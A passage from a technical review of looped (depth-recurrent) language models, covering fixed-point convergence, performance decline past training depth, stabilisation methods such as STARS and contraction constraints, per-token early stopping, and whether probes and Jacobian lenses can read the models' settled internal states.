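Zhu and colleagues also gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the responses, which kept getting less harmful as the number of iterations rose from 1 to 8. They interpret this as better safety alignment, and the smaller model's internal states did separate harmful from harmless prompts more clearly with more iterations. Past iteration 4, though, the responses may also have been rated less harmful because the models were less capable and wrote less useful answers, and it's unclear from the ratings which explanation is right.

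### Small steps that add up

Ouro's answers change little after iteration 4, despite the loss of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues asked the smaller model whether the two questions in each of 1,000 pairs meant the same thing. The answers from iterations 2 and 3 matched on 551 pairs, but from iteration 4 onwards, each iteration's answers matched the next's on almost all of them. The researchers suggest that either the model had not learned to reason beyond four iterations or its answer was converging to a fixed point.

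Blayney and colleagues ran four models on 256 GSM8K examples and found no fixed point for one of them, Ouro. They measured how far each layer's state was from its value at iteration 128. Huginn, Parcae and a converted Llama model approached that value quickly and stayed there. Ouro kept drifting, although its change from one iteration to the next also shrank to a low level.

A state can still move far as its steps shrink. Suppose it moves by 1/t at iteration t, always in the same direction. The steps shrink towards zero, but between iterations 8 and 128 the state travels a total of 2.7, more than 20 times the length of its step at iteration 8. A rule that stopped iterating when steps became small would stop even though this state never settles.

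One practical test of convergence uses the memory that a language model keeps during generation. Each new token attends to stored vectors, called keys and values, from earlier tokens, and a looped model normally stores a separate set for every iteration. If the states have settled, keeping only the last set should be enough. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Huang and colleagues cite tests in which doing this barely affected Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K but made Ouro's collapse. Zhu and colleagues had found almost no loss in Ouro (78.85% against 78.92%) when they kept only the last set while the model wrote its answer. Doing so while the model read the prompt lowered accuracy by more than ten points, so the conflict may be explained by a difference in how the two tests handled the prompt.

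### What the layers do when the loop settles

When a block reaches a fixed point, each of its layers settles at its own state, as mentioned earlier. Suppose a block has two layers, the first of which adds 3 while the second halves the result. The whole block is z → (z + 3)/2, with a fixed point at 3, and the state between the two layers is 6. Starting from 6 and applying the layers in the order halve, then add 3, gives 6 again. Blayney and colleagues prove this for any number of layers. For two, if

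B₂(B₁(z)) = z and y = B₁(z),

then applying B₁ to both sides of the first equation gives B₁(B₂(y)) = y. So y is a fixed point of the same loop, entered one layer later.

The attention patterns must then stop changing too. An attention layer scores every pair of tokens and converts the scores into weights, which determine how much information each token takes from the others. Each score multiplies one token's vector by another's, with a learned matrix in between. If we replace the vectors with a single number x and the matrix with a number m, the score is m·x². When x changes to y, the score changes by

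m·x² − m·y² = m·(x + y)·(x − y).

If |x| and |y| are at most B, this change is at most 2B·|m| times the distance between x and y. Blayney and colleagues prove the matrix version, in which the attention weights change by at most a constant times the change in the layer's input, so the weights settle as the input does.

The bound limits the change per iteration, so it allows slow drift. Ouro's attention patterns changed very little from one loop to the next over the first eight iterations, but later deviated from their trained form.

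In ordinary transformers, layers at different depths do different jobs, which researchers call *stages of inference*. Roughly, many early layers gather information from other tokens, middle layers build a representation of the text's meaning, and late layers turn that representation into a prediction of the next token. Blayney and colleagues tracked the first job with a mixing score, which is 0 if each token takes information from only one token and 1 if each token takes information equally from itself and all earlier tokens.

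Most of the looped models repeated all the stages in each iteration, rather than using early iterations to gather information and late ones to make the prediction. Within one iteration, the converted Llama's mixing scores had a correlation of 0.89 with those of an ordinary Llama model, compared with 0.47 for Ouro's and −0.24 for Huginn's. Parcae's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with those of a non-looped version of the same design.

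Over longer runs, the converted Llama's layers kept the same roles, while Ouro's stages drifted away from those in training. Huginn is an example of a model that tolerates extra iterations without resembling an ordinary transformer. Its layers behaved almost identically in each of the last 64 iterations, even on the question where one of its tokens had the largest orbit.

### Setting the spectral radius directly

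Comparing Huginn with Ouro can't show that instability causes overthinking, because the models also differ in their training data, training depth and use of recall. Blayney and colleagues therefore trained a set of small networks that differed mainly in stability. They started from the 140-million-parameter version of Parcae, which has recall. Its update adds a linear part, A·z_t + B·e, to a nonlinear part, R. Parcae normally learns the matrix A under a constraint that keeps its spectral radius below 1. Blayney and colleagues replaced A with a single number ρ, which is then the spectral radius of the linear part, and trained networks with ρ set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Another network kept the learned A for comparison. The number of iterations in training varied randomly around a mean of 8, with a maximum of 16, and the tests ran for up to 128 iterations.

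With ρ = 1, the size of the state kept growing, and perplexity rose outside the range of depths used in training. In the stable networks, both stayed steady. The stages of inference followed the same pattern. From iteration 17 to 128, the mixing scores of the network with ρ = 0.25 stayed close to their values at iteration 16, while those of the network with ρ = 1 moved far from theirs.

As in the one-number example, the value 1 is critical because the linear part then keeps the whole state and adds another B·e at every iteration. After 128 iterations it has added 128 copies of B·e, while training never produced more than 16. The update R could have cancelled this growth, but it evidently did not learn to.

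This is the best evidence that instability itself can make a looped language model overthink, because the networks were designed and trained the same way apart from this one setting. It is also a stricter test than most, since no network had run for more than 16 iterations in training. The benefit of stability was limited, because perplexity in the stable networks stayed level from 16 to 128 iterations instead of improving.

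### Fixed and random training depths

In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, Logan (2026) compared fixed and random training depths in small models with recall. The main model was trained with a random number of iterations, typically about 8 and never more than 32. Its loss on web text fell from 3.80 with one iteration to 3.20 with eight, then stayed within 0.001 of that value at 16 and 32.

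Two smaller models, trained on simple stories, show the effect of training depth. The first always ran for four iterations during training, while the second ran for a random number with a typical value of four. The table gives their loss (lower is better).

| Training | Loss at 4 iterations | Loss at 16 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Always 4 iterations | 1.97 | 2.50 |
| Random number of iterations | 1.886 | 1.883 |

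The increase from 1.97 to 2.50 corresponds to a 70% rise in perplexity. Recall evidently did not prevent overthinking here, just as it did not in the chess networks without progressive loss. The model with random depths was also slightly better at four iterations, the depth where the other model specialized, so its robustness did not make it worse there.

Logan suggests that the depth where gains stop follows the depths used in training, since the two models trained with random depths levelled off at about 4 and 8 iterations. If so, running a model past its usual training depth would improve it little. But two small models are weak evidence for a general rule, and Huginn's gains on some tasks stop well before its mean training depth of 32 iterations.

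Training at a fixed depth doesn't always lead to overthinking. Huang and colleagues trained language models with recall at exactly five iterations and ran them for 64. Perplexity rose by more than 25% when the gradient passed back through all five iterations in training, but by at most 2% when it passed through only the last two. This is probably because a gradient limited to two iterations can't tune all five as a single routine. It can only make the last two better at continuing from the state they receive, which is similar to what progressive loss does. The decline of Logan's fixed-depth model also fits this explanation, since its gradient covered all four iterations.

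### Extra iterations on multi-step questions

Ordinary text gives no clear measure of how many steps a prediction requires. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, created a task where that number is known. They invented 200 entities and 10 relations, with each relation linking every entity to exactly one other. A question names an entity and a chain of relations, and the answer is the entity at the end of the chain. "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine*" has the same form, with two steps. The networks had to memorize the individual facts in training and combine them without writing down intermediate results.

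The networks had four layers and no recall, and were trained with either a fixed number of iterations or a random number between 2 and 8. In one comparison, all of them trained on chains of up to 12 steps. When run for only as many iterations as in training, they could not answer questions much longer than that. With more iterations, the network trained with 6 iterations reached 14 steps, and the networks trained with 8 and with a random number both reached 19. Neither Logan's model nor the sweep with Parcae showed this continued gain beyond the training depth.

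The gains did not last. Kohli and colleagues measured the margin between the right answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer. In the networks they plotted, the margin rose to a peak and then declined for every chain length. An answer stays correct until its margin reaches zero, so the decline does not change the answer at first. But longer chains had lower peaks, so their margins had less far to fall before the answer became wrong. Training with random depths made the decline much slower.

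Results for fixed depths also varied between training runs. Kohli and colleagues trained five networks that differed only in their random seed, using five iterations and a standard initialization. Two did not overthink, although one of these gained nothing from extra iterations. The other three improved to varying degrees and then lost accuracy. The networks trained with random depths were robust in all three of their runs, which used the modified initialization from the main experiments.

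Kohli and colleagues also say recall did not solve the problem on this task, but they give no figures. The table compares models with different designs. "Level" means accuracy or perplexity hardly changed in longer runs.

| Model | Recall | Iterations in training | Longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | yes | random, mean 32 | level or small gain |
| Ouro | no | 4, after an early phase with 8 | decline |
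| Modified Parcae, ρ = 0.25 | yes | random, at most 16 | level |
| Modified Parcae, ρ = 1 | yes | random, at most 16 | decline |
| Logan, random depth | yes | random, at most 32 | level |
| Logan, fixed depth | yes | 4 | decline |
| Huang et al., full gradient | yes | 5 | decline |
| Huang et al., short gradient | yes | 5 | nearly level |
| Kohli et al., fixed depth | no | up to 8 | gain, then often decline |
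| Kohli et al., random depth | no | random, at most 8 | gain, then slow decline |

No single feature guarantees that performance stays level with extra iterations. Three models with recall decline, and one of them was also trained with random depths. The models that stay level all have recall, plus either random depths or a short gradient. Performance keeps improving most clearly on the task where longer questions require more steps, as with the prefix sums and mazes. A benchmark average or a loss on ordinary text could hide a similar gain on a few difficult tokens.

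### When each token has settled

Tokens in the same text need different numbers of iterations. To measure this, Logan computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions from successive iterations and counted a token as still changing if the divergence exceeded 0.001. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For a choice between two tokens, a change from 89% and 11% to 90% and 10% gives a divergence of about 0.0005.

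By this measure, the median token had settled by iteration 6. At iteration 7, 33% of tokens were still changing. At iteration 8, when the average loss stopped improving, 10% were still changing, and at iteration 16 only 0.1% were. On average, whitespace settled first and content words last.

Tokens in Huginn also converge at different speeds. Geiping and colleagues found that the states for key parts of a question converged especially slowly. Huang and colleagues counted a token as settled once its state changed by less than 2% per iteration, and found that later tokens often settled before earlier ones. The correlation between a token's position and the iteration at which it settled was only 0.14.

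A model could therefore save computation by deciding separately for each token when to stop iterating. Geiping and colleagues stopped Huginn when the KL divergence between successive predictions fell below 0.0005. It stopped sooner on high-school mathematics than on moral scenarios, which took 3.5 more iterations on average. Its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, hardly changed (5.56 against 5.63 without early stopping). Starting each token from the previous token's final state saved another one or two iterations.

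In Logan's model, a rule of the same kind matched the quality of eight iterations with an average of 4.94. This saved no time because the test program still ran every token for the full number of iterations and discarded the extra ones. Logan also trained a simple classifier to predict from the current state whether a token's top prediction would change again. Using this classifier saved almost no iterations, with an average of 7.99 for the same quality.

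A learned stopping rule can do better than stopping when the state changes little. Zhu and colleagues trained a small component of Ouro to predict whether another iteration would reduce the error. It outperformed the simpler rule on MMLU, but only by one or two percentage points at an average of two to three iterations. Logan's classifier had a different target, which may explain why it did so much worse.

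On multi-step questions, Kohli and colleagues found that stopping on a small KL divergence often ended the run too early, when the prediction had almost stopped changing but was still uncertain. They added a second condition, that the prediction's entropy be below 3, which improved accuracy. An entropy of 3 is about the uncertainty of an even choice between 20 tokens, so the condition rules out only very uncertain predictions. Their KL threshold of 0.01 was also 20 times as high as the one for Huginn, and a stricter threshold might have prevented some of the early stops.

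## Can training make extra iterations harmless and still useful?

A recurrent block can be perfectly stable if it ignores its latent state. Suppose it computes f(z, x) = g(x), where z is the state and x is the input. The Jacobian with respect to z is then zero, and every starting state leads to the same end state after one iteration. Further iterations leave that state unchanged, so they can neither harm nor improve the answer.

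A block that carries a lot of information from one iteration to the next can build up a long computation, but it also carries its errors forward. Most of the methods below make long runs safer by weakening the effect of each state on the next, which risks limiting what the loop can compute.

### Twelve ways to normalize an addition network

*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied this trade-off in small networks that add two four-digit numbers. The researchers trained each network on 100,000 random problems with a single transformer layer applied four times, then ran it for many more iterations. They compared twelve arrangements, with three kinds of normalization in each of four positions.

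The kind of normalization made almost no difference, but the position did. Two of the positions are forms of inner normalization, which rescales what goes into a sublayer and leaves the state itself alone. If N is the normalization and h the sublayer, the simplest version is

z → z + h(N(z)).

These networks stayed accurate for a few iterations beyond the fourth, then lost accuracy as the state grew and drifted far from any state the output head was trained on.

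The other two positions are forms of outer normalization, the simplest version of which is z → N(z + h(z)). With both, the state stayed bounded and settled, but accuracy dropped even sooner because the state settled at values that didn't decode to the right sum.

Yang and colleagues then tried several common remedies. Adding layers before and after the loop hardly changed the outcome. Penalizing the distance between successive states also had little effect, perhaps because a state near a fixed point can move very little even when that point repels it.

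Training at random depths helped much more. With inner normalization, accuracy held far beyond the depths used in training, although the state still drifted. With outer normalization, the end states were closer together, but training became unreliable and some networks never learned to add.

### Why outer normalization helped elsewhere

These results seem to contradict Labovich, who found that outer normalization makes looped networks more stable and often more accurate. The most likely explanation is that the addition networks lack recall. Labovich's theory predicts that networks without recall can settle only in preset states, and outer normalization without recall also gave poor results in Labovich's experiments.

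Outer normalization kept the state bounded in both studies, but only recall could keep the problem in the state. Yang and colleagues didn't add recall to their networks, so nobody has tested this explanation directly. The training also differed. Labovich used progressive loss with up to 30 iterations, while the addition networks always ran for four.

Recall, which gives the model the input at every iteration, may not remove the whole disadvantage of outer normalization. Movahedi and colleagues trained two versions of FPRM, their sudoku solver with recall, and both improved when they ran for longer than in training. The version with outer normalization stopped improving after about half as much computation as the version with inner normalization and scaled-down updates, though levelling off early is a much milder problem than losing the answer.

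### A penalty on sensitivity

Yang and colleagues' method, STARS, combines random training depths with a penalty on the spectral radius of the block's Jacobian J. Computing the radius exactly is impractical because J is so large. For a 15-token addition problem, the state has 7,680 numbers and J has about 59 million entries. The usual shortcut is *power iteration*, which starts with a random vector v of length 1, then repeatedly multiplies it by J and rescales the result to length 1. The vector usually turns towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and the length of Jv approaches the spectral radius. Software can compute Jv without building J.

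STARS uses only one step, because longer chains of steps can produce abnormal gradients. For each training example, the algorithm does the following:

1. Draw a random number of iterations t and run the model to the state z_t.
2. Draw a random direction v and compute Jv at that state.
3. Add λ·‖Jv‖² to the ordinary loss, with λ = 0.1 in the main experiments.

With a single step, v is still a random direction, so the penalty doesn't measure the spectral radius. Averaged over all directions, ‖Jv‖² equals the squared Frobenius norm of J (the sum of its squared entries) divided by the number of dimensions. Yang and colleagues had rejected the Frobenius norm as a penalty because it restricts the model too much.

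The average penalty can be larger or smaller than the squared spectral radius. The matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) has a squared spectral radius of 0.25 but an average penalty of 2.25. A symmetric Jacobian in 1,000 dimensions with one eigenvalue of 2 and the rest 0 is unstable, but its average penalty is only 0.004. A low penalty therefore doesn't guarantee a stable fixed point. Training also applies the penalty at whatever state the run has reached, which may be far from a fixed point.

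The penalty also keeps shrinking the Jacobian after the radius has fallen below 1, because the penalty is lowest when the Jacobian is zero. In a network without recall, a Jacobian of zero would erase information about the problem along with the errors. This may be why the addition networks were hard to train when λ was 0.15 or 0.20.

With λ at 0.1, the addition network was 100% accurate at every number of iterations tested, and its state converged. This is compatible with Labovich's theory even though the network has no recall, because it writes the sum one digit at a time and each position needs only about ten preset answers. The experiment shows that extra iterations can be harmless, but it can't show that they are useful, because all the problems have the same length and the network already solves them.

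### STARS on mathematics problems

In a harder test, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro on 400,000 mathematics problems, once with ordinary training and once with STARS. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K and the average across five mathematics benchmarks, at 2, 4 and 8 iterations.

| Model | GSM8K, 2 | GSM8K, 4 | GSM8K, 8 | Average, 2 | Average, 4 | Average, 8 |
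|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Ouro | 76.9 | 75.2 | 58.2 | 64.5 | 67.4 | 55.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0 | 80.1 | 60.1 | 65.3 | 70.5 | 53.0 |
| STARS | 75.9 | 82.0 | 74.5 | 66.9 | 74.2 | 65.6 |

The paper's headline figures are differences in percentage points. On GSM8K, the original Ouro's accuracy falls 20.47 points from its peak, from 78.70% to 58.23%, which is a loss of about a quarter of the peak. With STARS, accuracy falls 8.26 points, from 82.71% to 74.45%, which is a loss of a tenth. STARS also raises the peak by 4.01 points.

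Comparing STARS with the original Ouro overstates what STARS adds, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems also helps. At four iterations, ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about five of the seven points gained on GSM8K. The benefit of STARS is clearer at eight iterations, where it scores 14 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning.

However, the STARS model was trained at depths from 1 to 16, and roughly one draw in six would have exceeded eight iterations. The model therefore lost eight points within its training range. Random depths and the penalty each slowed the decline when used alone, but the results appear only as curves, so each one's contribution is hard to quantify. The full method took about twice as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy doesn't always rise with more iterations.

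### Making the whole block a contraction

Constraining the weights can rule out instability, which a penalty only discourages. Bear and colleagues designed a convolutional puzzle solver whose block is always a contraction, or very nearly. They rescale each layer that acts on the state to keep the layer's norm just below 1, and use activation functions whose slope never exceeds 1.

The residual connection must also change. If h stretches distances by at most K, then z + h(z) can stretch them by up to 1 + K. The researchers replace the sum with a weighted average, (1 − γ)·z + γ·h(z), which can't stretch distances when K is below 1. The recalled input passes through a separate layer that needs no limit, because adding the same vector to two states doesn't change the distance between them.

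The block is a contraction, so it is path independent by design. Bear and colleagues describe their bound as approximate. One likely reason is that they measure a layer's norm from its kernel, the small set of weights the layer applies at every position. A kernel of three weights of 0.577 has norm 1 by this measure but multiplies a constant signal by 1.73.

The constraint weakens signals that must travel far through the input. In these networks, information needs roughly 100 iterations to cross a 512-bit string. If the block shrinks every difference by a factor c per iteration, at most c^100 of the first bit's effect is left by the time it reaches the other end. That is 37% for c = 0.99, but 0.003% for c = 0.9. Bear and colleagues therefore kept the factor as close to 1 as they could.

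On prefix sums, 28 of 30 constrained networks with 32 channels scored above 90% on 512-bit strings, compared with two of the 30 unconstrained networks. Training used at most 30 iterations, too few for information to cross a string of that length, so the successful networks must have benefited from iterations beyond their training depth.

The results on other tasks were weaker. When trained on 9 × 9 mazes, the constrained networks often learned trivial solutions that failed on larger ones, so the researchers trained on 17 × 17 mazes instead. On chess, the constraint made little difference. The researchers also tried the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. On random 30-city problems, twice the size of those in training, the networks' trips had an average length of 6.0. That was shorter than random trips, which averaged 15.0, but longer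 than the 3.5 achieved by always going to the nearest unvisited city.

### A weaker condition with one fixed point

Contraction is not the only way to guarantee a single fixed point. *Monotone operator equilibrium networks* (2020) introduced equilibrium models that solve

z = σ(W·z + U·x + b),

where σ is the activation function, and that restrict the matrix W so that v·(W·v) ≤ (1 − m)·‖v‖² for every vector v, with m above 0. For a single number w, this only means that w is at most 1 − m. Large negative values are allowed, although they would break a contraction.

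Take z = max(0, −5z + 6), whose only solution is z = 1. Plain iteration from 0 gives 6, 0, 6, 0 and so on forever. An *operator splitting* method mixes the old state with the new value before applying the activation:

z → max(0, 0.75·z + 0.25·(−5z + 6)).

Starting from 0, this gives 1.5, 0.75, 1.125 and 0.938, which approach 1. The guarantee therefore applies to the network when it is run with a suitable solver. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) describes how to build the margin m into the weights so that splitting methods converge at a steady rate.

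Extra steps in such a model only bring the state closer to an end state that the weights and the input determine. They are harmless, and useful until the remaining error no longer affects the answer.

### Parcae's limit on the carried-over state

Parcae applies a constraint to only part of the block, the matrix A in its update A·z + B·e + R(z, e). Prairie and colleagues make A a diagonal matrix with entries

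exp(−Δ_i·exp(a_i)),

where Δ_i is a learned positive number and a_i is any learned number. Whatever values training chooses, each entry lies between 0 and 1, so every component of the state fades unless the other two terms renew it.

This made training much more reliable. Parcae converged at all five learning rates tested, while unconstrained models converged only at the lowest rate with inner normalization and at the two lowest with outer normalization. Prairie and colleagues conclude that outer normalization is unnecessary once A is constrained.

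The mathematical guarantee covers only the system without the nonlinear part R, so the evidence that the full model is stable comes from measurement. For example, if an entry of A is 0.9 and R adds a slope of 0.2 in the same direction, disturbances in that direction grow by 10% per iteration.

Prairie and colleagues ran four sizes of model, from 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters, for up to twice their mean training depth. The gains levelled off near the mean in all four. In a separate set of models, with mean depths from 2 to 12, the loss after T iterations followed the curve

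L(T) = L_∞ + Z·e^(−z·T),

where L_∞, Z and z are fitted numbers. The floor L_∞ matched the loss that their scaling law predicts for a model run at its mean training depth. Training with more iterations lowers the floor, but running an already trained model for longer only approaches it.

### LayerNorm as a gain control

Even with inner normalization, the network has some protection against instability because the block becomes less sensitive as the state grows. LayerNorm works like RMSNorm but first subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, so it also shrinks disturbances more when the state is larger.

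A rough calculation shows how far this goes. Suppose each iteration keeps a fraction a of the state and adds an update of size r. The state settles at size r/(1 − a). If the update would multiply a disturbance by g at size 1, it multiplies it by g·(1 − a)/r at this larger size. The slope of the whole iteration is then at most

a + (1 − a)·g/r.

The protection grows at the same rate as the room for error shrinks. The slope is guaranteed to stay below 1 only if g is smaller than r, and LayerNorm does not ensure that. With g/r = 0.5, raising a from 0.5 to 0.99 raises the slope from 0.75 to 0.995, which leaves almost no margin below 1.

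Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, found this pattern in very small networks modelled on Parcae. As the carried fraction grew, the block became less sensitive at its fixed point, but not by enough to guarantee contraction. The fixed points were still stable because the spectral radius stayed below 1, though the margin narrowed as the carried fraction approached 1.

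Reducing the carried fraction nearly to zero would restore the margin, but Buehlmaier's experiments suggest that it can also stop the network from learning. On a copying task with several steps, networks trained at a fixed depth learned equally well with fractions of 0.5, 0.02 and 0. When the training depth was random, only networks with a fraction of 0.5 learned the task. The networks had at most 32 numbers per position, so larger ones may behave differently.

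### Bounded states and true fixed points

FPRM, the solver that stops when its state has almost stopped changing, also relies on scaling. Movahedi and colleagues multiply the state by α₁ before adding each sublayer's update, and by α₂ before adding the input for the next iteration. Both numbers are between 0 and 1, and the size of the updates depends on them. After a whole iteration with n sublayers, the new state consists of a fraction k = α₂·α₁^n of the old state plus new material whose size is at most

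(1 − k)·(‖x‖ + α₂·c),

where c is the largest output that a sublayer can produce. The state therefore can't grow much beyond ‖x‖ + α₂·c, however long the model runs.

A bounded state can still cycle forever without converging. Convergence is guaranteed only if α₂ times the largest factor by which the layers can stretch a distance is below 1, and the training doesn't enforce this. Movahedi and colleagues start α₂ at a small value, which improved accuracy, and then let the model learn it without constraint, because too strong a contraction would limit what the model can compute.

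When FPRM ran for more iterations than in training, its sudoku accuracy rose and then levelled off. On a task that involved computing running products of permutations of five objects, models trained on sequences of 32 permutations solved at least 98% of sequences of 128, using more iterations for longer sequences.

Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning on the Simplex*, tested whether FPRM stops at fixed points. They ran the public model on 1,000 sudoku puzzles, of which it solved 89%. One more undamped iteration would have moved the typical final state by about 3% of its length, and every one by at least 0.1%. FPRM's stopping rule allows this because its tolerance is 10%.

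On one puzzle, the largest eigenvalues near the stopping point were −0.13 ± 1.03i, with absolute value 1.04. Damping with a step size below 0.966 would have made the iteration stable, but the step size was still about 0.99 when the model stopped. The model returned the right answer while its state was spiralling slowly outwards, so stopping doesn't prove that the model has reached a fixed point.

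Daulbaev and colleagues propose a model in which a fixed point always exists. The model's state holds a probability distribution over the digits for each sudoku cell, along with some auxiliary entries. Each iteration computes new distributions and averages them with the old ones. The set of all such states is bounded, closed and convex (it contains every weighted average of its members). By Brouwer's theorem, any continuous rule that maps this set into itself has at least one fixed point.

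The theorem doesn't guarantee that iteration will reach a fixed point. On the numbers from 0 to 1, the rule z → 1 − z has a fixed point at 0.5, but a state that starts at 0.2 alternates between 0.2 and 0.8. Training still has to make the right fixed point reachable, and on a few test puzzles the model settled on a stable but wrong grid.

The model solved 95.1% of sudoku puzzles, compared with 94.2% for FPRM, and 92.0% of mazes, compared with 87.0% for FPRM. Some of the gain on mazes may come from a different output format, since the model predicts a direction for each open square instead of marking the path.

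*Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) bounds the state more simply by keeping it on a sphere, which removes the need to coordinate FPRM's scaling factors. But a sphere is not convex, so Brouwer's theorem doesn't guarantee a fixed point. For example, rotating a circle by ten degrees moves every point on it.

### Solving for the fixed point during training

Equilibrium models avoid a fixed training depth because training adjusts the end state itself. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) applies this to language with Attractor Models. An ordinary transformer, the backbone, first produces an initial output. A smaller recurrent block then refines that output until the state stops changing or the solver reaches its limit. The block also receives the backbone's initial output at every step, as recall.

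In a 60-million-parameter version, 99.7% of tokens converged with recall. Without it, only 12.4% did, and perplexity rose from 34 to 52.

Their convergence theorem assumes that the block is a contraction in some region around the fixed point, which they note isn't guaranteed after training. They also argue that training alone keeps the block stable. The factor (I − J)^{-1} makes the implicit gradient explode as an eigenvalue of J approaches 1, which would prevent training from crossing that point.

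The measured convergence is better support than this argument, which has two gaps. First, in one dimension, the factor 1/(1 − a) is only 0.5 at a = −1, where a state begins to alternate between two values. Second, the language models were trained with the one-step gradient, which leaves the factor out.

Extra iterations were harmless but almost useless. Performance peaked after a single refinement step, and the backbone's proposal was nearly as good with no refinement. During training, the backbone had learned to predict roughly where the solver would end up. The loop still seems to have improved the model, because the 140-million-parameter version had a perplexity of 18.3, against 19.1 for Parcae and 21.5 for an ordinary transformer. The loop helped by training the backbone, and users could run the finished model without it.

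The solver had no backbone to start from on sudoku. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad report 91.4% accuracy with 27 million parameters, but Movahedi and colleagues got only 71.4% when they tried to reproduce the result.

### Learning the distribution of training depths

Random depths make long runs safer, but they also spend training on depths that users may never need. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, let the model learn how often to train at each depth from 1 to 64. The learning rule has three parts:

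- It raises the probability of a depth when the model predicts text better there than its recent average.
- It rewards a spread-out distribution, measured by entropy.
- It penalizes a mean depth that differs from a target of 5.

The first part alone would concentrate training on the depths that already work best, and the entropy term counteracts this. In the largest models tested, with 1.6 billion parameters, removing the entropy term lowered GSM8K accuracy from 47.9% to 36.5%. These tests kept only the last iteration's keys and values in memory, which works well only if the states have nearly settled.

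At five iterations, the learned distribution gave only 0.7% to 1.8% lower perplexity than a fixed broad one, but it stayed stable in longer runs. The two scored almost the same on GSM8K (47.9% against 47.6%). A model that always trained at five iterations reached 50.6% when it could keep every iteration's keys and values, but 21.2% when it kept only the last iteration's. Training a model so that its state settles therefore seems to reduce its accuracy somewhat at the training depth.

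Huang and colleagues prove that keeping only the last set gives the same predictions in the limit, but the proof assumes that the block is a contraction. The evidence that the model is robust in long runs is experimental, and longer runs brought little gain. The largest model did best on GSM8K at six iterations, just above its mean training depth of five.

The table compares what each method guarantees with what happened in longer runs.

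| Method | Guarantee | Result beyond the usual training depth |
|---|---|---|
| STARS | none | level on addition, decline on mathematics |
| Bear and colleagues | one fixed point, reached from any start (approximate bound) | accuracy rises on longer strings |
| Monotone networks | one fixed point, reached by a suitable solver | more exact solution |
| Parcae | stability of the linear part only | level |
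| FPRM | bounded state | accuracy rises, then levels off |
| Attractor Models | convergence if the block is locally a contraction | level from the first step |
| Learned depths | none without assuming contraction | roughly level |

Accuracy rose in longer runs only on puzzles, where harder or longer problems need more steps. Among the methods that showed this gain, the one by Bear and colleagues has the strongest guarantee, but they tested it only on small convolutional networks. None of the language models in the table has a guarantee that covers the whole block, and the evidence that extra iterations don't harm them comes only from the depths and benchmarks researchers tested.

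## Does stability make the hidden computation easier to read?

Researchers often study a model's internal states with *probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict some fact from those states. Different layers of an ordinary transformer may represent the fact differently, so a probe trained on one layer may fail on the next. In a looped model, a probe trained at one iteration should work at all later ones if the latent state and attention patterns have stopped changing, but it may fail if they keep drifting.

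### Probes carried from one iteration to another

A linear probe computes a score w·z + b from the state z, and the sign of the score gives the prediction. If the state moves by a distance d, the score changes by at most ‖w‖·d. With ‖w‖ = 2 and a score of 1, the prediction can't change until the state has moved by at least 0.5. Near a fixed point the probe will therefore keep working, but only because it receives almost the same vector each time. Using the same probe on iterations whose states still differ is a harder test.

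In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) ran this test on a version of the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro, using probes that ranked candidate answers to a question by quality. At an early layer, the probes put a best candidate first in 40% of cases at iteration 1, 56% at iteration 2 and 63% at iteration 3, compared with 28% by chance. Probes trained at iteration 2 or 3 worked at iteration 4 without measurable loss, but those trained at iteration 1 lost 11 to 21 points there.

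However, the first iteration doesn't seem to use a different code. At two of the three layers tested, a probe trained at iteration 4 did about as well at iteration 1 as a probe trained at iteration 1. At the third layer, it did about five points worse. Kirin's explanation is that the first iteration represents answer quality along the same direction but more weakly, so a probe trained on that iteration estimates the direction poorly.

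These results don't show that settling helps. Kirin found that probes from iteration 2 also transferred well in the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro, whose state drifts. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* counts a token's state as settled if its last steps are less than a quarter as large as its first ones, and reports that only 10% to 19% of that model's tokens settled within six iterations. A model can evidently keep encoding a fact in the same direction while the rest of its state changes. Drift might still make probes fail in longer runs, but Kirin stopped at iteration 4, the training depth. Huginn, which does settle, showed no clear advantage. At its eighth iteration, a probe trained on the first iteration did nine points worse than one trained on the eighth.

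The evidence of a benefit is better for the *Jacobian lens*, a linear map that estimates how a change to one state affects a later state, averaged over many texts. Combined with the output head, it translates a state into words. Once the state has settled, every iteration has the same Jacobian, so a lens that spans a given number of iterations should stay the same for the rest of the run. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Huginn came very close to this. Lenses fitted separately for the states after iterations 8 and 12 had a cosine similarity of 0.9991, compared with 0.43 when they were misaligned by one iteration.

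Stability also limits how many iterations back such a lens can read, because disturbances die out near a stable fixed point. Huginn's lenses read content reliably only from the one or two iterations before their target, although averaging over texts with different Jacobians may cause some of the loss at earlier iterations.

A model's prediction can also keep changing while its state settles. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* reports that at least 98% of Huginn's tokens settled within 16 iterations, yet the most likely next token changed about 1.5 times per token along the way. In Ouro, whose state drifts, more than three quarters of answer tokens already had their final prediction after the first iteration, so an observer could read the next token sooner than in Huginn.

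### A settled state keeps no record of its route

In a path-independent model, the end state depends on the input alone. Suppose a model has to compute (a + b)·c, and its state consists of two numbers, p and y, with the rule

p → a + b and y → c·p,

where y is the answer. The table shows two runs with a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4.

| Iteration | First run (p, y) | Second run (p, y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (7, 1) |
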